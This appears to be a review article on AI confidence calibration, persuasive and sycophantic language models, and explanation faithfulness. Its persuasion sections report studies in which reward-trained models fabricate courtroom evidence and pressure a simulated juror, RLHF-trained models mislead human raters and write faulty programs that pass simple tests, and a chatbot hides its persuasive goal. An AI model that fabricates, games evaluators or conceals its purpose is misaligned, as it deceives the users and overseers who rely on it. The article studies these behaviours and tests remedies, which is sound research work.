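*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a designer who can choose any predictor whose ECE stays below a limit, which allows more options than requiring perfect calibration. If the limit were 0.05 and the judge took forecasts at face value, the prosecutor could assign a 50% probability of guilt to 70 defendants, of whom only 43% were guilty. Convictions would rise from 60 to 70, and the judge would be right 60% of the time, which is worse than with no forecasts. The loss from miscalibration would be 0.10, which is twice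 the ECE and the most that Hu and Wu's upper bound allows.

### What the user already knows

The guarantee of no swap regret applies to a user who has only the forecast. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that calibrated confidence can mislead a person who also has information of their own, such as a doctor who can examine the patient.

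For example, suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 40% chance of being ill and another 100 patients a 60% chance. The doctor notices a worrying symptom in some of them:

| AI's probability | Ill, among patients who worry the doctor | Ill, among other patients | Ill, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | no such patients | 60 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated across all patients. But among those the doctor is worried about, patients the AI puts at 40% have an actual risk of 80%, while patients it puts at 60% have an actual risk of 60%. A doctor who sensibly assumes that a higher probability means a higher risk would rank these patients in the wrong order.

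Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence aligned if this reversal never happens, meaning that, at any given level of the person's own confidence, higher AI confidence never goes with a lower chance of the outcome. They proved that, with perfect alignment, a person can decide optimally while always treating higher AI confidence as stronger evidence. A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately within groups of cases in which the person is similarly confident. In the example, the AI would then give the worrying patients probabilities of 80% and 60%.

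*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) studied 703 people who played an online card game with an AI's help. Players tended to do better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and recalibrating the AI's confidence to align with theirs improved both alignment and results. This requires data on how confident people are before they see the AI's answer, which tests of a model alone don't provide.

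### Is the most accurate AI the best teammate?

A person who checks doubtful answers by hand doesn't need the AI to get those answers right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) therefore argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if it is reliable where people depend on it.

In the main experiments, the modelled user either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. Accepting earns 1 point if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The user always solves problems correctly but loses half a point for the effort, so solving earns 0.5. Accepting an answer with confidence q earns 2q − 1 on average, which is at least 0.5 when q is 75% or more. Below 75%, the user does better by solving the problem alone, so the AI's answer doesn't affect the score.

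Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of this team. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. The tests covered two types of model on each of four datasets, about lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. The payoff calculated from the model's probabilities rose in six of the eight comparisons, but the payoff the team would actually have received fell in all eight. An exhaustive search over simplified versions of the datasets found classifiers that raised the actual payoff on new data for only two of the four datasets, by 0.007 or less.

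One result on the artificial data suggests that the main problem was sometimes underconfidence rather than accuracy. A more flexible classifier was right on every case, but its team earned only 0.854 per case. With an AI that was always right and always at least 75% confident, the team would have earned 1. The shortfall came from underconfidence, which made the user solve about 29% of the cases unnecessarily. The users were all simulated and trusted the AI's stated confidence completely.

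### When people see exaggerated confidence

People often make too little use of good advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to answer 32 two-option questions by moving a marker along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were. Participants then saw advice on the same scale and could move the marker again. The researchers told them the advice came from an AI, but it was an average of earlier participants' answers. The advice was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

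| Task | People alone | The advice | People after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| A person's income level | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

On every task, people would have been right more often if they had always copied the advice, but they changed their response only about half of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people react to advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The resulting display exaggerated the advice's confidence and never showed a value close to 50%.

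In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, about half saw the exaggerated version of the advice, which improved final accuracy on nearly every task. Among British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was larger on tasks with more accurate advice, as the researchers had predicted from simulations.

Exaggerated confidence helped because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. But the exaggeration also made wrong advice look more certain. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display can mislead users and warn that the method isn't suitable for practical use. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was too high. Over a longer period,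 they might have learned to discount it.

A less accurate AI gave the opposite result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs, with three options for each. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points after they saw the calibrated AI's answers, compared with 6.5 points for the underconfident AI and 7.2 points for the overconfident one.

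People who saw the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct answers, and people who saw the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong ones. Only about a quarter of each group noticed which way the confidence was off, and most thought it was about right.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. Those with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their overall results did not significantly improve. Being told about the overconfidence had reduced their trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence.

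These findings are compatible with those of Vodrahalli and colleagues if the effect of exaggerating the AI's confidence depends on how much more accurate the AI is than the person. When the AI is 90% accurate and people are 64% accurate, persuading people to follow it more often nearly always improves their decisions. If the AI is only 70% accurate, more of the answers people accept will be wrong. This explanation is untested because no experiment has yet varied the accuracy gap and the displayed confidence together.

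### Can people learn to correct for miscalibration?

Hu and Wu's ideal user would eventually learn that events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do the same. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. The participants had to decide whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. After each of 50 rounds, participants saw whether they had judged it correctly.

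| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. When the AI's confidence was reversed, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers may be able to tolerate some miscalibration if it is consistent and users can learn from experience.

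The experiment gave people unusually good conditions for learning. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell whether its answer was right 97% of the time, and participants got feedback immediately. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a chatbot's user may never find out. Overconfidence did the most harm before people had time to learn. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds, but only 19% in the last ten.

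Better calibration also can't improve a decision if the user ignores the displayed confidence, and people can pay little attention to it when they have other information to rely on. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of AI. The displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and its effect depended on the quality of the AI's explanations.

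### Skills that remain without the AI

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomised experiment that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and could stay there after they stopped using it. The shift was smaller when people were told immediately whether their decisions were correct. A confident AI worsened the calibration of people who were already overconfident.

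People who copy an AI's confidence can become overconfident even if the AI is well calibrated. A classifier that is right 94% of the time should be very sure of most of its answers, but a novice who is right 70% of the time should not be as sure. This helps to explain the white blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, where novices became better calibrated after practising with a classifier's underconfident probabilities but not after practising with recalibrated ones.

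Before the practice, all the novices judged 100 images and learned the correct answer after each one. A third group then practised with yes-or-no classifications instead of probabilities, and its calibration did not improve either.

The people who saw the underconfident probabilities ended with a calibration error of 0.041, close to the display's 0.036. The recalibrated display had an error of 0.005, but over 80% of its probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The novices already gave such extreme answers almost half the time, and seeing this display did not change that.

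People who saw the underconfident display became less certain in general, but they did not learn which cells deserved less certainty. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. After the researchers adjusted for each person's overall certainty, the judgments of people who had seen probabilities were no more informative than those of people who had seen none. The underconfident display therefore helped these novices because they were overconfident, and it could make a cautious person's calibration worse.

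The experiment tested people in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. While the AI is present, a display that understates a 94% accurate classifier's certainty could lead people to reject good advice, as they did in the 2024 experiment with city photographs. Conversely, people who decide better while they see Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggerated display may become more overconfident when they work alone.

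A system could avoid having to choose by showing different numbers for different purposes. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and openly labelling any version adjusted for teaching. Nobody has tested whether an underconfident display still improves people's calibration when they know it understates the AI's certainty.

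## Do more persuasive or more agreeable systems tell less truth?

In most experiments so far, making a model more persuasive or more agreeable also made it say more false things, but no theorem shows that this must happen. A true statement can change beliefs as much as a false one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor influences a judge with accurately reported test results.

A speaker who is free to say false things can still have an advantage over one who sticks to the truth if listeners can't tell the difference, because the first speaker has more claims to choose from. The size of the advantage depends on whether false claims persuade people more than true ones would, and on whether the speaker has enough true claims to use.

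### Persuading with facts

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o then extracted the factual claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search scored the 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. A score above 50 counted as accurate. In a sample, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

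About four-fifths of all the claims were accurate, but the share varied with the instructions. Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. When told to supply facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

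Changes to the models themselves had mixed effects:

| Change | Opinion shift | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion (two Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (the same models) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

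Hackenburg and colleagues also identified the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training. These moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up, and produced 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Of these claims, 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% for the average set-up. Each conversation therefore contained, on average, about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and 6 or 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

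### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Accuracy could fall as persuasion rises because falsehoods persuade people, or because a model that has to supply more facts makes more mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to make up information. Compared with an instruction to supply facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the instruction added so few inaccurate claims, the test could easily have missed a modest increase in persuasion from them.

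Across all the set-ups, those with more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, there was no sign that including more false ones helped. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making more claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts and fewer than 10 otherwise, and to make that many it probably had to go beyond the facts it could state reliably.

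Removing such errors could still make a model less persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that rate also applied to deleting claims, removing the six or seven false ones from the most persuasive conversations would lower persuasion by about 2 of the 15.9 points, unless the model could replace them with true ones. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a correlation.

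The relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy also varies between models. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained in different ways, larger size did not guarantee accuracy. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

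Volume also seems to have helped the AI in the 2026 contests against expert persuaders. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead of about 4 points over specially coached debaters disappeared. The limits reduced both words and claims, but a separate analysis linked persuasion more closely to claims than to words.

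Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only true claims had persuaded listeners, the number of accurate claims should have accounted for more of the variation. Listeners were unlikely to discount the false claims because they couldn't recognise them. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners suspected their partner of making things up, and false claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones were. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners could not favour the accurate ones because they couldn't tell which they were.

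A smaller experiment provides weak further evidence that false material isn't especially persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from different sources. Texts from a model trained on conspiracy websites changed attitudes less than texts from the same model after further training on persuasive arguments. However, this compares the effects of different training material, not of accurate and inaccurate texts.

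### A persuasive chatbot with few false claims

If errors are a by-product, a more knowledgeable model should make fewer of them when following the same instruction. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the exact 2025 instruction to supply facts. It talked with 1,500 UK adults about 60 of the issues from the earlier study. Among people who saw no label or warning, support for the assigned policy rose by 12.6 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the claims with the same method and found that 95.7% of 12,681 were accurate, compared with 62% for GPT-4o under this instruction.

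More than half of the failed claims scored exactly 50, so many failures were borderline. But the two studies differ in more than the model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade, and their fact-checker searched the web as it stood in August 2026.

The newer model also made about 8.5 claims per conversation, compared with GPT-4o's 25 or more, partly because conversations could last at most six rounds instead of ten. The result shows that a chatbot can be persuasive while saying few false things, but accuracy might not stay this high if the model had to make three times as many claims.

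The experiment also changed how much people were persuaded without changing the chatbot. A label telling some participants that they were talking to an AI made practically no difference. Others also read the chatbot's instructions and learned that its goal was to change their opinion. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, although 95.2% of the claims they saw were accurate, compared with 96.3% for people who saw no label.

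About half of the effect therefore depended on people not having this information. The chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, so it could mislead people about its purpose while getting nearly every fact right. Checking claims one by one also can't show which true facts a persuader left out.

### Rewarding a model for winning over an audience

The models in these experiments were told to be persuasive, but most had not been trained for it. Training can pull a model away from the truth more strongly than instructions do, because it reinforces whatever worked. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, and were told to stay truthful.

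For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for false or misleading content. The table shows the results for text feedback. Wins are the trained model's share of contests against the original, minus 50%:

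| Task and model | Extra wins | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs.

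Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Such errors could still break consumer law or misinform readers, and a company might send millions of messages.

These results don't suggest that models have to say false things to win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no more often, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often. The reward depended only on the readers' choices, so it didn't penalize false details that readers liked or didn't notice.

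Training used simulated readers, but the gain in persuasiveness also appeared with people. Human buyers preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The test didn't establish whether the descriptions they preferred were the misleading ones.

### Fabricated evidence in the courtroom

Fabrications are easier to identify when a persuader has a fixed set of facts. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey, each with a list of evidence. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. After each turn, the juror gives a probability of conviction. Any evidence the prosecutor presents that has no basis in the list counts as a fabrication.

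Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors for 100 steps against a sceptical juror who started at 10%. The reward was the total rise in the juror's probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The average rise grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. Fabrications increased from about one per game to more than six.

The models also distorted real evidence more often and pressed the juror to change its belief. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in nearly all games after training against the sceptical juror, and in 73% after training against one who started at 50%. The trained models invented more facts in two tasks outside their training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

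The fixed list of evidence may help explain why fabrication increased so much. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a prosecutor who has used all the real evidence can add more claims only by inventing evidence. A chatbot discussing public policy has many more facts to draw on.

Wei and colleagues compared tactics across 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher probability that the juror would convict, but honest tactics such as logical argument were also positively associated with conviction. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could favour whichever effective tactics the model found most easily.

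### Remedies for fabrication

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent the problem with guidance, a prompt that defined 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 clean examples, which were games without any forbidden tactics, played either by the model itself or by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that appeared in a game. The table shows how much each remedy changed the number of different forbidden tactics per game:

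| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalties | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples and penalties | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

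When reinforcement learning rewarded only the juror's change of belief, without penalties, the models quickly returned to forbidden tactics, even when their written reasoning showed that they could identify those tactics. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples remained somewhat better than the others.

Penalties had a more lasting effect but limited the gain in persuasiveness. With guidance and penalties, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 75% and 130% when the reward covered belief alone. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples to the guidance and penalties raised the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. Combining all three remedies gave the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty, similar to that of the more capable GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

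The penalty applied only once for each kind of tactic, so after the first fabrication a prosecutor could add five more without further penalty. A fabrication that raised the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points still increased the reward. Penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced distortion, the category that includes fabrication.

Another possible remedy is to help a model recognise evidence it has invented. The models had become worse at this as reinforcement learning progressed, and they made more mistakes when asked during the game than outside it. Some of the fabrications may therefore have been errors rather than deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues added training that made the models almost perfect at telling real evidence from invented evidence. But the models used forbidden tactics about as often as before, because they were still rewarded for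 whatever convinced the juror.

Most of the increase in dishonesty thus came from a reward that didn't depend on truth. The smaller gains under penalties suggest that honesty also made arguments less persuasive to this juror with this limited evidence, although a better training method might reduce that effect. One weakness of the experiment is that the same model acted as juror, checked for forbidden tactics and set the penalties. Some of the apparent improvement could consist of tactics that this model doesn't detect, and human jurors might react differently.

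### Training for approval

When raters can't fully check an answer, reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward a model as much for sounding right as for being right, even though persuasion isn't an explicit goal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect when models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and when they wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

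After the training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the output, but the share that was correct hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to make wrong answers more convincing by citing selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

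Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

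The critique is about the evidence, but the incentive is hard to dispute. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests, so one that failed all the others earned as much as a correct program. A model can also exploit raters by flattering them, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. This conflict comes from using approval as a proxy for correctness. It would disappear if raters could reliably identify every error and approved only correct answers.

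### Warmer replies and more errors

A model can become less accurate even when it isn't rewarded for approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the researchers collected 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone without changing the content. They fine-tuned five models on these conversations, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version.

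The warm models made more mistakes in all four areas tested. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the increase was often large in relative terms.

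The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but one trained to be warm might call coughing an interesting response.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The effect of warmth depended on what the user had said:

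| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 6.8 points |
| With admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| With sadness | 11.9 points |
| With a false belief | 11.0 points |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The first figure differs slightly from the 7.4-point average because it comes from a separate analysis. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's mistaken belief. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

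Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth itself was responsible:

- **Cold training.** They fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with replies in a direct, unemotional style. Error rates changed by between −13 and +3 percentage points, so fine-tuning as such did not explain the decline.
- **General ability.** On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals. The one exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
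- **Refusals.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. Adjusting for length still left an increase in errors of 7.0 points.
- **Prompting.** Asking two of the original models to be warm, without any training, also increased errors, but less and not as consistently.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, in which training for warmth "can reduce accuracy". Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced that warmth made chatbots up to 30% less accurate, which is the upper end of the range, not a typical result. The *Nature* article presents the team's own research, so it isn't an independent replication.

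The cause is less clear than in the courtroom, where fabrication directly increased the reward. The warm replies kept the content of the originals, so the training was not meant to teach the models errors. One plausible explanation is that people often soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, and a model that learns to write like a caring friend may pick up this habit along with the tone.

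Warmth doesn't require agreement, since a doctor can comfort a patient and still correct a dangerous belief. The fine-tuning taught a warm style without separately rewarding correct answers, so these experiments don't show whether a model trained for both warmth and accuracy would still make more mistakes.

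## Does a faithful explanation cost accuracy?

Developers who want explanations that are faithful and not just convincing may restrict the kind of model they use or how it works out its answers, which can lower accuracy. The measured loss ranges from nothing to more than 30 percentage points. The largest losses came from making a model's reasoning easy for others to check, which doesn't by itself make the reasoning faithful. Training a model to describe its own decisions more accurately has so far caused little or no loss of accuracy on its tasks, although not every study measured this.

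### Testing what nobody can observe

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and seeing how the model responds. Suppose a model is given the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. A tester then inserts the word "secretly", and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Since only that word changed, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

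Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They turn the idea into a score, which is the correlation, over many questions, between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the word. A model that mentions every inserted word, or none of them, scores zero.

This test can detect only influences that someone thought to insert. The program that searches explanations for the inserted word can also miss a paraphrase. Some versions insert a misleading hint instead, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests of this kind become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint has no hidden influence to disclose.

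Other tests alter the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A tester can cut it short, insert a mistake, replace it with dots or reword it, and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably didn't need it. But Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, point out that these tests check only whether the text and the answer are consistent, not what happens inside the model. A newer test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. This test changes the model itself, but it covers only knowledge that the model wrote down, so it misses any influence that the reasoning omits.

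Mayne and colleagues ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, another AI model, sees the first model's answer about one patient and predicts its answer about a similar patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

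If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model itself, not just good general reasons for the answer.

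Explanations can also mislead. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

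An explanation can predict a model's outputs without describing what caused them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a tool that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in US data, so a defendant's race could predict many of the tool's outputs even if the tool never used it. On these grounds, Rudin criticises ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which relied on a simplified model of COMPAS that included race.

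### Why the tests disagree

A model's answer should stay the same when a tester rewords its chain of thought without changing the meaning, but should change when the tester inserts a mistake. A model that becomes more sensitive to its reasoning may do better on the mistake test and worse on the rewording test.

Sun and colleagues found signs of this when they trained three small models on one test at a time. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 set-ups. Across all tests that alter the reasoning, training on one improved another in only 96 of 144 cases. Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases.

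They also merged pairs of trained models. For Llama 3.1 8B, merging the model trained on shortened reasoning with the one trained on dots raised the first score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the second from 0.15 to 0.38. But the rewording score, which should be zero, fell from −0.022 to −0.040.

The choice of faithfulness test can also affect accuracy. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) used two such tests to choose which of a model's own explanations to include in its prompt as examples. The tests often ranked the explanations differently. Choosing the explanations ranked most faithful raised accuracy slightly on average but lowered it for some combinations of test, task and model.

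### Models that people can read

If a model is simple enough, people can read its decision process directly and don't need a separate explanation. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box, a model too complex or secret to inspect, can never be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it.

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, as many researchers assumed they must be, especially when the data are structured and have meaningful features, such as a defendant's age. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors but does no better than three rules based on age and the number of past crimes. Using so many factors also makes mistakes on the form more likely. If the person filling it in gets each factor wrong 1% of the time, 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

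Later comparisons on structured data support Rudin. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a single decision tree is right about 72% of the time on data from the US credit-scoring company FICO, about the same as the best black boxes. The organisers of a competition using these data had thought no interpretable model could be so accurate. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable model scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. The interpretable model took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

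One reason a simple model can match a complex one's accuracy is that, on many datasets, many different models reach nearly the same accuracy. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simpler model is guaranteed to be about as accurate as the best complex one, but not every dataset meets them.

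Interpretability can improve accuracy. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could understand the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved performance significantly.

Critics accept much of this for structured data but question how far it applies to other data. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) notes that some of the most important medical uses of AI, such as analysing scans, rely on black-box models because the data are so complex. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues instead that interpretable neural networks can solve even the hardest vision benchmarks without losing accuracy.

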